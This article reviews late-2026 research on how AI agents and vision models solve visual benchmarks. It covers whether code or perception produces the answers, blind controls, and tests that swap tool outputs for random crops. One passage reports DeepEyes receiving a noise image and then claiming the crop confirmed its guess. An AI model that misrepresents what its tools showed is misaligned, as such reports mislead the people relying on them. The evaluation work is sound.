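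Each task also has only five pictures. A model that can solve 30 percent of such pictures would still score zero out of five about one time in six, so a zero on one task doesn't prove that a model can't do it. The totals for whole families of tasks are more reliable.

The image generator could also have merged two ropes or dropped a bead, which would make the official answer wrong. Such errors were probably rare, since people saw the same redrawn pictures and nearly always agreed with the official answers. The paper doesn't report how the agents did on the original clean drawings, so it is unclear how much of their difficulty came from the realistic textures and how much from the crossings and irregular shapes.

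### Puzzles that do not state the rule

*Visual Cipher Bench* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 40 original puzzles, each made up of one to three black-and-white drawings. Agents are told only to examine the images and submit a single answer. They have 60 minutes in an offline sandbox with Python and basic numerical and image libraries. They get no feedback while working, and only an exact match counts as correct.

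One puzzle, Closed Stock, shows 15 numbered seals and several small pictures joined by arrows, with a closed chain of 15 empty circles at the bottom. The solver has to realize that each seal stands for a word and that each arrow joins two words into a compound. Seal 3 points to a horn on one page and a box on the other, so it could be SHOE (shoehorn, shoebox) or POST (posthorn, postbox). Only one sequence links all 15 words in a loop. It begins HOUSE, BOAT, RACE, HORSE, SHOE, which rules out POST. The answer is the seal numbers in that order. A program with a list of compound words could find the loop quickly, but the agent has to know to look for one.

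The puzzles fall into four categories of ten. Spatial puzzles involve operations such as folding and rotation, which the drawings usually show. Logic puzzles involve working through constraints. In rule induction, the solver infers an invented rule from examples, and knowledge puzzles rely on conventions such as Morse code or wordplay. Hong and colleagues ran eight models at a total of 29 combinations of model and effort setting, three times each. These are the percentages solved by the top three models at their best settings in November 2026:

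| Model | Spatial | Logic | Rule induction | Knowledge | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 21.7 |

The other five models never succeeded in more than one of their 120 attempts at any setting. Three of the five, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, ran in Anthropic's coding harness, which may not have suited them.

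Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from its lowest setting to its highest increased its score on the spatial puzzles from 20 to 80 percent, but on rule induction it didn't score above 3.3 percent at any setting. Across all the models, only 5 of 870 attempts at rule induction succeeded, and in some of those the agent had guessed a word that fitted the theme.

Every puzzle comes with a reference program that finds the answer from the images alone, so code can do everything the 40 puzzles require, including the extraction, once someone knows what to program. In ActiveVision, by contrast, the agents knew what they had to find but often couldn't write a program that found it reliably.

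### What happened when agents got the rule

Hong and colleagues wrote two hints for each of ten puzzles to test whether the missing rule was the main obstacle. One hint described only how to represent the puzzle, and the other stated its rule. In the representation hint for the puzzle Fickle Neighbors, each cell holds a card with an arrow and a shade, and a circle marks a visitor who moves between cells. In the rule hint, the visitor moves one square along the arrow and the card it leaves changes shade. The rule hint also covers how the row then shifts and how the arrows in the column turn.

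Three OpenAI models tried each puzzle three times under each condition, which makes 90 attempts per condition. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Category | No hint | Representation only | Rule only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 38.9 | 44.4 | 61.1 | 66.7 |
| Logic | 3.7 | 14.8 | 22.2 | 29.6 |
| Rule induction | 0.0 | 3.7 | 85.2 | 88.9 |
| Knowledge | 16.7 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 44.4 |
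| All ten puzzles | 12.2 | 16.7 | 51.1 | 57.8 |

Stating the rule raised the overall score from 12.2 to 51.1 percent and reduced timed-out attempts from 51 to 29. The representation hint had a much smaller effect, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gain.

The size of the overall gain depends heavily on which puzzles were in the test. The rule hint produced 35 more correct answers, and 23 of them came from three rule-induction puzzles. The hint also gave away a lot. For Fickle Neighbors, it nearly specifies the program the agent needs to write.

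Hong and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is discovering rules rather than carrying out long plans. The results strongly support this for rule induction, but on the logic puzzles the agents still failed more than three-quarters of the time even when they had the rule. Some of those failures may have come from misreading the drawings. A correct transcription of each picture, like those Rodríguez Salgado supplied for MazeBench, would help test this, but neither hint provides one.

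Code can be very useful for discovering a rule, but the agent first has to think of the right candidate, so having Python didn't make up for a missing rule. The working of agents that ran out of time shows that they often tried one broad family of rules after another, or every combination of unknown values, without using clues in the picture to narrow the search. Agents that submitted wrong answers had usually found a rule that fitted some of the examples and hadn't tested it on the rest. In successful attempts, the agents wrote down several candidate rules and used every example to eliminate the wrong ones.

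ARC-AGI poses the same obstacle when a model receives the grids as numbers, because the numbers describe the grids completely but don't include the rule. Two experts checked the puzzles and solutions in Visual Cipher Bench, but Hong and colleagues report no human success rate, so GPT-6 Astra's 26.7 percent can't be compared with what a person would manage in an hour.

### Perception errors in the newest models

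The ActiveVision scores date from July 2026, and models have improved since. In November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models without tools on 544 questions meant to be easy for people, 316 of which include an image. In one of these image questions, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them.

GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured reliability. They arranged the questions in groups of four close variants and estimated how often a model would get all four right in four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. Here are those percentages for two of the four broad categories:

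| Model | Maths and algorithms | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5 | 73.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3 | 62.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8 | 30.5 |

ActiveVision's results probably understate what current models can do, because it tested the older Fable 5, and Fable's vision score doubled between versions 5.1 and 5.2. But apart from GPT-6.2 Astra, even the leading models were clearly less reliable on vision than on simple maths. More reasoning didn't close the gap, as raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort added 42.4 points in maths and algorithms but only 3.1 in vision.

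Perception errors made up 73 percent of all wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31 percent, and miscounted objects for 23 percent. Both kinds of mistake would also corrupt a symbolic state. The percentages are approximate because an AI model sorted the errors, but a second model reached almost the same total for perception. They also mostly describe weaker models, since the five highest-ranked models produced about 9 percent of the wrong answers.

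Of the failures that the AI model examined, 16 percent involved partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. Simple pixel code is unlikely to be a good substitute for looking in these cases, because overlapping keys of the same colour merge into a single patch.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, solving 65.6 percent in at least one of three tries, compared with 96.8 percent in a single try on *Humanity's First Exam*. No model scored above 27.5 percent on counting.

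Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the questions. Su and colleagues removed questions that models had already mastered. Kelly and colleagues required only that at least one model in a small panel of mostly older models had answered a question wrong. Neither score is an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra misreads an ordinary picture.

Other work from the second half of 2026 also suggests that models still have trouble extracting information from images. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) reports results for GPT-6 Astra and five other systems on 55 vision benchmarks. General-purpose systems increasingly succeeded when they could organize a picture around objects, but larger gaps remained on tasks that needed precise geometry, such as following a rope through a tangle. *StateSight* (2026) tests how well models reconstruct spatial arrangements from images, and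 the largest group of errors came from misperceiving or wrongly reconstructing the picture.

*Vision-as-a-Tool* (2026) proposes letting a coding agent call a separate vision model to inspect images and check the agent's results. In the hedge maze, this could have exposed the false route if the vision model had identified the shaded hedge correctly.

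## When a program gives the answer, where was the visual work done?

The agents' mistakes on ActiveVision were fairly easy to trace, because their programs confused hedges with paths and cobblestones with strands. A correct answer is harder to trace. The program may have measured the picture, or it may only have drawn an answer that the model had already found by looking. Luo, Yu and colleagues tried to separate these cases in *Solve Vision with Code* (November 2026). They kept the programs that three agents wrote for a set of visual tasks and reran each one on a different picture.

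### A benchmark for video generators

The tasks come from VBVR-Pro, a benchmark that Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built for models that generate images or video. It tests what they call native visual reasoning, in which a model works out a problem by generating pictures instead of putting it into words. Each task gives the model a picture and a written instruction, such as to move a figure through a maze, and a video model has to generate a video in which this happens. One design principle was that the solution should depend on spatial relations, movement or changes in the picture "rather than purely linguistic deduction".

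The benchmark has 500 tasks, five of each of 100 kinds. Each kind has its own scoring program, which finds the relevant objects in the video by colour and shape, follows them from frame to frame, and compares them with the known solution. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), which introduced the benchmark's predecessor, gives an example with a maze, keys and doors. Moving the figure properly was worth 30 percent of the score, collecting a key 35, reaching the matching door 25, and doing these in the right order 10. A system can therefore average 0.9 without solving 90 percent of the tasks.

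People scored 0.974 on VBVR-Pro's predecessor, but that figure can't be used as a human score for VBVR-Pro because the tasks and scoring changed. One video model scored 0.685 on the old benchmark and 0.517 on the new one.

Xu and colleagues also ran a blind control on an image-generating model they had trained. Without the picture, its score fell from 0.638 to 0.064. The instructions alone are evidently far from enough to score well, so a system that does must be getting information from the picture somehow.

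### Coding agents on the same tasks

Luo and colleagues, several of whom also worked on VBVR-Pro, gave the 500 pictures and instructions to coding agents. Each agent had to write a program that draws the video. The agents couldn't see the solutions or call an image or video generator, and they had one attempt at each instance. VBVR-Pro's unmodified scorer graded the results.

The three main agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table also includes the best of 23 open-weight models and the best video model.

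| System | Perception | Spatiality | Transformation | Abstraction | Knowledge | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.942 | 0.903 | 0.908 | 0.964 | 0.872 | 0.923 |
| Claude Code | 0.934 | 0.901 | 0.933 | 0.828 | 0.851 | 0.894 |
| Gemini CLI | 0.960 | 0.816 | 0.884 | 0.887 | 0.850 | 0.893 |
| GLM-5 | 0.723 | 0.482 | 0.546 | 0.477 | 0.492 | 0.572 |
| Best video model | 0.488 | 0.771 | 0.840 | 0.741 | 0.699 | 0.670 |

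Perception tasks involve finding, counting or comparing things in the picture. Spatiality tasks cover positions and navigation, and transformation tasks cover operations such as moving and rotating. Abstraction tasks require the system to infer a rule, and knowledge tasks draw on things like physics or how a clock works.

The best video model is a version of the open model Wan2.2 that Xu and colleagues trained on VBVR-Pro tasks. Luo and colleagues say it was trained by reinforcement learning, with the benchmark's scorer as the reward. That seems to be a mistake, since Xu and colleagues report such training only for a smaller model, which scored 0.548. Either way, the best model was trained on 50 of the benchmark's 100 kinds of task. It scored 0.808 on those and 0.532 on the rest. Seedance 2.0, the highest-scoring commercial video model, scored 0.499 overall.

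The agents' lead was by far the largest in perception, where they scored nearly twice as high as the video model. Luo and colleagues warn that this gap exaggerates the agents' advantage, because most perception tasks amount to locating and measuring objects, which code can do exactly. Code also suits many of the spatial tasks. All three agents got full marks on the mazes, and 39 percent of the programs for spatial tasks contained an explicit search, such as breadth-first search.

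### How fair is the comparison?

The agents had tools and up to 30 minutes for each task, whereas each video model generated a single video. The time limit probably mattered little, since Codex took a median of 22 seconds, Claude Code 105 and Gemini CLI 218, and none ever ran out of time. Unlike the video models, the agents could measure the picture and revise their work. Claude Code checked its video on 94 percent of tasks. Codex did so on only about 14 percent and still scored highest, so checking doesn't explain the whole gap between the agents and the video models.

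Generating only one video may be a more serious handicap. Video models of this kind start from random noise and remove it step by step. Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, found that such a model settles on a route through a maze in the first few steps. On 4-by-4 mazes, the pattern of movement after 5 of 40 steps was already 93 percent similar to the final one. It is therefore possible to give up on bad routes early. A budget of 400 steps pays for 10 complete videos, or for starting 73 and finishing only the most promising:

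73 × 5 + 35 = 400

Newman and colleagues raised success on long mazes from 7 to 67 percent by screening routes in this way and joining short videos into longer ones. Some of that gain came from the program that picked the promising routes, which had access to the positions of the figure, the goal and the obstacles. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) also reports better maze results as the number of samples rose from 1 to 16. Neither study used VBVR-Pro, but both suggest that a score based on one sample understates what a video model can do.

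The scores also reflect how well each system draws. A program can copy the first frame and change only the pixels that need to change. A video generator redraws the entire scene and may alter objects that should stay the same, so it could work out the right move and still lose points. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* describes such alterations as a common failure of the untrained Wan2.2. The 0.253 gap between Codex and the best video model is good evidence that coding agents do these tasks more reliably, but it doesn't measure how much better they reason about pictures.

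### High perception scores with little or no looking

GLM-5 outscored every video model except the best one, apparently without being able to process images directly. Luo and colleagues ran it through Amazon's Bedrock service, where it accepts only text, according to AWS's *GLM 5*. It had to identify what was in each picture using code that measured the pixels. Even so, it scored 0.723 in perception, compared with 0.488 for the best video model.

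Qwen3-VL-235B accepts images but scored only 0.025 overall, largely because it delivered just 70 of the 500 videos. Several open models never ran any code. For the weaker systems, the benchmark mostly tested whether they could operate a coding tool.

Gemini CLI could view the images, but it opened the image file in only 10 of the 500 instances. Instead, it ran an average of 17 pixel measurements per task, and it had the highest perception score, 0.960. So when an agent can run code, a high score in this category is very weak evidence about its vision encoder.

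Measuring may have worked better than looking on one perception task, which was to find the largest angle in a triangle. Gemini CLI scored 1.000, Claude Code scored 0.600, and Codex, which tends to rely on looking at the picture, scored 0.200. But there were only five triangles, and Codex may have lost points for some other reason.

### Running each program on a second picture

In 1,385 of the 1,500 runs by the three main agents, the final program solved the task it was written for. Luo and colleagues ran each of these programs on another task of the same kind. They call a program depictive if it takes its answer from the new picture, and propositional if it draws the old answer again. The names come from a debate in psychology about whether mental images are stored like pictures or like descriptions.

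One task shows three orange circles of increasing size, followed by an empty space and four possible answers. Claude Code's program measured the circles as 21, 39 and 57 pixels wide. Each is 18 pixels wider than the one before, so the next should be 75 pixels wide. The program then compared the four options with the expected size, colour and shape. Codex chose the same option while working on the task, and its program only drew the explanation and highlighted the choice at fixed coordinates.

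Simplified, with made-up names and coordinates, the two programs look like this:

```
# Claude Code
widths = measure_circles(picture)       # 21, 39, 57
step = widths[1] - widths[0]            # 18
target = widths[2] + step               # 75
highlight(best_match(options, target))

# Codex
highlight(x=640, y=800)
```

Both videos got the same score. But suppose the circles in a second picture are 30, 42 and 54 pixels wide. The first program would look for a circle of 66 pixels, while the second would highlight the same spot as before, whatever was there.

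The table gives the percentage of programs of each type. The last column is for programs that got only part of the new answer right or drew a different wrong answer.

| Category | Depictive | Propositional | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | 45 | 6 | 49 |
| Abstraction | 33 | 26 | 41 |
| Knowledge | 27 | 28 | 45 |

In perception, 67 percent of the programs were depictive. Luo and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the tasks require. Code can find and measure objects when it runs, but an agent more often works out a rule or recalls a fact before it writes the final program. This is plausible, but between 41 and 49 percent of the programs in the table fit neither label. Some may have measured part of the picture and relied on fixed values for the rest.

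The share of depictive programs also differed by agent, at 61 percent for Claude Code and 35 percent for Codex. Codex still had the best overall score, and its best category was abstraction, where only 24 percent of its programs were depictive.

### What the second run misses

In a similar test on Vis2State, Jin and colleagues edited the symbolic state and checked whether the program's answer changed. The test here changes the picture instead, so it covers extraction as well as solving. If a program finds the right answer in a picture it has never processed, it must be reading that picture, and its method works for more than one case.

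That is good evidence about the final program but much weaker evidence about how the agent found the answer, because the agent may have looked at the picture, or measured it with other scripts, before writing the program.

In one task, the agent had to draw a red ring around the second-largest circle. Codex received the picture as an image and named the answer in words, "the medium-sized circle at the lower right". It then wrote a program that did not use this description. The program separated the coloured regions from the background, sorted them by area and ringed the second largest. It also ringed the right circle in a second picture, which had four circles instead of three. The program is clearly depictive, but the model had already found the answer by looking. The program's measurements still helped place the ring exactly.

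In another task, a figure had to move through a grid of numbered cells by a shortest path. Codex made one measurement to locate the figure, read the route from the image, and typed the nine corner cells of the route into its program. The program filled in the cells between the corners and drew the movement. This program is propositional, but the model did most of the visual work. (That doesn't mean it planned the route visually. As in MazeBench, it may have searched a grid in its written reasoning.)

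Fixed values don't always come from looking, however. About 17 percent of Gemini CLI's programs were propositional, although it hardly ever opened an image. It got the values from scripts that it ran earlier in the session. The type of final program and the source of the agent's information can therefore combine in all four ways:

| How the agent learned what was in the picture | Final program measures the picture | Final program repeats fixed values |
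|---|---|---|
| The model looked | Codex, second-largest circle | Codex, route through the numbered grid |
| Scripts measured the pixels | Most of Gemini CLI's depictive programs | Most of Gemini CLI's propositional programs |

An evaluator needs to know a run's row to tell whether the model used its own vision, but the second run shows only the column. The session logs help identify the row because they record when an agent opened an image or ran a script.

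Luo and colleagues also count a program as depictive if it crashes while measuring the new picture. Of the 15 programs for the second-largest circle, 12 got the new answer right and 3 crashed. A crash at that point shows that the program was written to read the picture, but not that its method works on other pictures. The 67 percent for perception is therefore not the share of programs that solved a second instance.

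Multiple-choice tasks can also produce the opposite error. If the correct option is in the same place in both pictures, a program that only repeats its old answer will get full marks and look depictive. With four options in random order, this would happen about a quarter of the time unless the evaluator picks a second picture with a different answer.

Luo and colleagues go further and suggest that depictive programs work somewhat like a person inspecting a mental image, and that code can therefore support a kind of visual reasoning. They present this as an interpretation and leave open whether it matches anything in human vision. The second run can't resolve that question. A program that sorts coloured regions by area counts as depictive because its output depends on the picture, whether or not the process resembles mental imagery.

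### Visual work in models that generate pictures

The same question arises for models that don't write code. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* describes a task in which the model should try candidate pieces in a gap one by one until one fits. The paper uses the phrase "correct answer, wrong method" for a trained video model that could generate a convincing search and place the right piece, even though the search on screen didn't necessarily reflect how the model chose it.

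Xu and colleagues ran a more direct test on a model that alternates between text and pictures as it works. They removed one or the other before the model continued. Its score fell from 0.638 to 0.533 without the intermediate text, and to 0.099 without the intermediate pictures. This suggests that the pictures contained most of the information the model needed, although a model trained to continue from its own pictures might also fail because the input differs from what it was trained on.

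### Why these pictures suit code

A program drew all of VBVR-Pro's pictures, with flat colours and exact shapes. Luo and colleagues point out that an agent can split such a picture into regions and grid cells and, in effect, recover the description the picture was drawn from. They caution that the agents' advantage may not carry over to real scenes, where objects are textured, overlapping and unevenly lit. Agents with code solved at most about half the tasks on ActiveVision's redrawn pictures, which suggests this caution is justified.

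The second run has the same limitation, because both pictures come from the same generator. A program that gets both right could still fail on a photograph.

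## How can an evaluator tell which route produced an answer?

An evaluator can change one part of the test, such as the picture, the access to code, or the results that a tool returns, and check whether the agent's answers change. The evaluator can learn more this way than by running the agent's program on a second picture, which can show that the program reads the picture but not how the agent found its original answer.

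### Blind controls

Removing the picture shows how much a model can answer from the question alone. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried this with 522 questions about things people infer from a picture or video at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra answered 53.6 percent correctly with the pictures and videos and 6.6 percent without them. People scored 93.1 percent.

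Most of the correct answers GPT-6 Astra gave without the picture or video look like luck. It tried each question three times this way and was right at least once on 67 questions, but right all three times on only 4. The successes came mainly on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of or behind another boat. A model guessing at random on such questions would be right all three times on about one in seven of those it got right at least once, or nearly ten out of 67.

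The 6.6 percent may slightly underestimate what a model can get from the text alone. The blind run used different instructions, which told the model to admit when it lacked information and not to guess. A model that guessed freely would probably get more of the two-way questions right. To isolate the effect of the picture, an evaluator should use the same instructions with and without it.

Many older benchmarks do much worse on this test. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) took 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks and gave five models only the text, eight times per question. The models answered 51.2 percent correctly on MMMU and 66.7 percent on AI2D, a benchmark about science diagrams. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent. *MMGist* then removed every question that the models answered correctly more than half the time on average, or more than 80 percent of the time for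 yes/no questions. That eliminated 9,465 questions, or 40.7 percent of the total.

A high text-only score shows that a model could answer without the picture, but the model may still use the picture when it has one, even if general knowledge would have been enough.

An ordinary blind control also misses patterns that a model could learn but hasn't yet. To find these, Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the benchmark itself. They split the questions into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the questions and answers in the other four. Training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench. In VSI-Bench, for example, dishwashers are all nearly the same size, so a model can learn the usual answer instead of measuring the dishwasher in the video.

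Training lowered the MMMU score by only 0.7 points. The questions have few patterns to learn, so correct answers given without the images come mostly from the models' prior knowledge.

The method can distinguish benchmarks that look alike in an ordinary blind control. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 percent on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 percent on MMStar, whose designers had filtered out questions that didn't need the image. Both scores are close to chance. Training raised the VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points but the MMStar score by only 5.4.

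A model doesn't normally train on the test answers, but it may train on similar questions. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. The model could therefore have made nearly all of the improvement without using the video better.

### Why these tests miss extraction by code

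Blind tests, which withhold the picture, cannot detect an agent that solves a maze with a program. The program has no pixels to measure without the picture, so the agent fails just as a model that relies on its vision encoder would. A low blind score shows that the answers depend on the picture, but not whether the model or a program read it.

Mazes are among the easiest visual tasks to hand to a solver, even though they look like an especially good visual benchmark by these standards. The question is nearly the same every time, so a text-only model can learn little from it beyond how often a maze has no route.

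An evaluator can adapt the blind control by hiding the picture from the vision encoder, leaving the file on disk, and letting the tools return only text. Apart from lucky guesses, the agent can then solve tasks only by measuring the picture with code. GLM-5, which couldn't process images, worked under nearly these conditions on VBVR-Pro. The adapted test shows what an agent can do with code alone, but an agent that can also view the picture may still choose to do so.

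An ordinary blind control can also fail if the evaluator removes the picture from the prompt but leaves the file on disk, because an agent with Python can still open it.

### A two-by-two test

To separate extraction from solving, an evaluator can vary two things: whether the agent receives the picture or a correct symbolic state, and whether it can run code. Suppose an agent tries the same 100 mazes under all four conditions and solves these numbers (the scores are invented):

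| | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 40 | 85 |
| Correct text grid | 75 | 98 |

Without code, the agent solves 35 more mazes from the grid than from the picture. The mazes are the same, so most of the difference probably comes from misreading the picture. With code, the difference shrinks to 13 mazes, so the agent loses much less when extracting the maze from the picture. Rodríguez Salgado made the same grid-picture comparison for two Claude models, using text grids for MazeBench, but did not include a condition with code.

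When the agent has the correct grid, it solves 23 more mazes with code than without it. The agent has nothing left to extract, so code must be helping with the search. When the agent starts from the picture, it solves 45 more mazes with code, but that gain combines better search with better extraction.

Code removed 45 of the agent's 60 failures with the picture (75 percent) and 23 of its 25 failures with the grid (92 percent). The difference of 22 does not establish that code solved 22 mazes through better extraction, because the agent had already solved 75 mazes from the grid without code, so code could have added at most 25 there. By percentage, code seems to have helped more with the grid.

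A better calculation assumes that the agent solves a maze only if it both extracts the grid and searches it correctly, and that the two are independent. Then

share solved from picture = extraction accuracy × share solved from grid

On these assumptions, code raised extraction accuracy from about 53 percent (0.40 / 0.75) to about 87 percent (0.85 / 0.98), and search accuracy from 75 to 98 percent.

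The assumptions can fail. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6.1 solved more mazes from pictures than from text, probably because the text format didn't suit it. The formula would give an impossible extraction accuracy of 109 percent. An evaluator can try several formats and use the one that works best, but the result still depends on which formats the evaluator tried.

Even with a suitable format, the four scores don't show how the agent extracted the grid when it had code. It could have measured the pixels, or enlarged the picture, read the grid by eye and typed it into a program. Hiding the picture from the vision encoder would help distinguish these routes. If the agent still solved about 85 mazes, measuring pixels would be enough to explain its score. If it solved only 10, it would need to see the picture at some point, perhaps just to work out the layout before writing the program.

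The agent's scores without code don't show how it searched, either, since it could have tried routes in its written reasoning. The agent should also have the same limits on output length and number of steps in all four conditions.

### Switching tools off

The simplest version of this comparison, with tools on and off, reveals the least about individual answers. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo and colleagues took the questions on which DeepEyesV2 had called a tool and compared its answers with and without tool access. With tools, 9.3 percent of the answers changed from wrong to right and 9.4 percent from right to wrong, so the net effect was almost zero even though nearly a fifth of the results had changed. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs, and an evaluator would need to repeat both conditions to find out how many.

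Switching tools on can also change how much a model reasons. Guo, Gu and colleagues ran 388 of their questions both in coding harnesses and with a single model call. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8 percent with a single call to 51.3 percent in Claude Code, and Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 41.2 to 57.7 percent. But both models also wrote 12 to 14 times as much reasoning in Claude Code, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement.

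The remaining mistakes give a clue about what the tools did. Across four combinations of model and harness, failures from missing a decisive detail fell from 154 to 110. Failures from misjudging depth, such as thinking that one object was directly above another because they overlapped in the picture, barely changed, from 102 to 101. This is consistent with agents that mainly zoomed in, because enlarging part of a flat picture reveals small details but adds no information about depth. Claude Opus 5 classified the failures, so the counts are approximate.

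### Replacing the images that a tool returns

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (August 2026), Wang, Peng and colleagues tested more directly whether an agent uses what its tools return. They compared each of six open models with and without tools that crop and enlarge parts of a picture. They then let the models call the tools as usual, but replaced every returned crop with one of the same size from a random part of the picture.

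The table shows results for four of the models on V*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of correct answers, and the last gives the average number of tool calls per question in normal runs.

| Model | No tools | Tools | Tools, random crops | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 2.1 |
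| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 1.1 |
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 1.0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0.1 |

With random crops, Mini-o3's score fell by 64.2 points and Thyme's by only 1.0. Thyme called a tool on only about one question in ten, so its small drop is weak evidence about whether it uses the crops it receives. DeepEyes is a better example of a model that didn't need its crops, because it called a tool about once per question and got one more question right with random crops.

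Mini-o3's 64.2-point drop is also much larger than the 5.5 points its tools normally added, so with random crops it did far worse than with no tools at all. Much of the drop came from retries. Mini-o3 often detected that a crop didn't match its request and tried again, which raised its average number of calls from 2.1 to 9.1. It reached the limit of 12 calls on 84.8 percent of the questions, and a run that ended without an answer counted as wrong.

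Wang and colleagues repeated the test but made each model answer when it reached the limit. Mini-o3 then scored 36.6 percent, still 51.2 points below its normal score. Qwen3-VL-8B recovered to 73.0 percent, 18.1 points below normal. So missing answers explain most of Qwen3-VL-8B's drop but only a small part of Mini-o3's. The rest of each drop could come from losing useful crops or from being misled by irrelevant ones, and this test can't separate the two.

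The choice of replacement also affects the score. When every crop was plain black, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8 percent, about twice its score with random crops. In one transcript, it treated the black image as a technical fault and answered from the original picture. A random crop looks like a normal result, so a model is less likely to ignore it.

DeepEyes responded differently in a run where Wang and colleagues replaced its crops with random noise. Asked what a glove was made of, it guessed rubber, requested a closer view to confirm this, and received the noise. It then wrote that the glove was "indeed made of a flexible material" and answered rubber. Someone who read only the text would think the crop had confirmed the answer.

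### Visual Evidence Gain

Replacing every crop changes what the model does next, so the effects of different calls run together. To measure one call, Wang and colleagues stopped the model at that point and compared its reaction to the real crop with its reaction to a random one. They didn't wait for a full answer. Instead, they added the marker that begins an answer and read off the probability that the model gave each option. They then calculated the gap

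g = P(correct option) − P(strongest wrong option)

The gap runs from −1, when the model is certain of a wrong option, to 1, when it is certain of the correct one. The Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) of a call is how much more the gap grows with the real crop than with a random one:

VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before)

Here is an invented example:

| | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Gap |
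|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After the real crop | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| After a random crop | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The real crop widens the gap by 0.50. A random crop widens it by 0.15, although it shows nothing relevant. The VEG is 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35, the part of the widening that depends on what the crop shows. The gap before the call cancels out, so VEG equals g_real − g_random. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over three random crops for each call.

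On V*, DeepEyes's gap grew by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one, so about 87 percent of the growth didn't depend on what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap grew by 0.200 after a real crop and 0.001 after a random one, so nearly all of the growth depended on what the crop showed.

A VEG near zero can mean that a model ignored the crop, or that it was already almost certain of the correct option, in which case even a very clear crop could add little. Qwen3-VL-8B had a gap above 0.95 before 64 percent of its calls. Its VEG averaged about zero on those calls and 0.55 on the rest. The model could clearly use a crop, but it often requested one after it had effectively settled on an answer.

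VEG also measures only the immediate effect of one crop. Average VEG was almost the same for Mini-o3 (0.063) and DeepEyes (0.053), yet using random crops throughout a run greatly lowered Mini-o3's score and left DeepEyes's unchanged. Much of that difference comes from what the models did after a bad crop, which VEG doesn't measure.

Wang and colleagues used these measurements to sort the runs into groups. They called a run "calibrated" if the model was not already sure of the correct answer, received at least one useful crop, and stopped calling tools in time. Only 20.9 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs on V* qualified, but these runs accounted for all of its net gain from tools. Wang and colleagues conclude that tool use can look effective in general when the benchmark gain comes from a minority of runs. However, the sorting makes this result more likely, because a crop counts as useful only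 if it moves the model towards the correct answer, so the calibrated group partly selects runs in which tools helped.

An evaluator can replace returned images for any model whose harness allows it. VEG also requires the probabilities of the answer options, which developers of closed models such as o3 don't provide.

### A model that never sees its crops

Random crops may hurt a model's performance partly because the model was trained with good ones. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training a model without returned images from the start. In its method, TextCall, the model can still write a request to crop part of a picture, but it receives a short note that the image output has been skipped instead of the crop. The original picture stays visible to the model throughout.

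Shao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 65,000 examples. One version received the crops it asked for, and the other received only the note.

| | V* | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Crops returned | 78.53 | 69.84 |
| TextCall | 78.01 | 71.23 |
| Original model, answering directly | 80.63 | 73.93 |

The two trained versions differed by one question in their V* results, so the returned crops were evidently not needed for these scores. Shao and colleagues suggest that the benefit of calling a tool comes from the text the model generates for the request, which specifies where to look and what to look for.

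The bottom row of the table weakens that explanation. The original model, answering directly without tools or extra training, did better than both trained versions. On these benchmarks, tool use brought no overall gain that either the crops or the text could explain. (The original model does much worse when it has to work in the tool-calling format, scoring 62.83 percent on V*, so the training did help it to cope with the format.)

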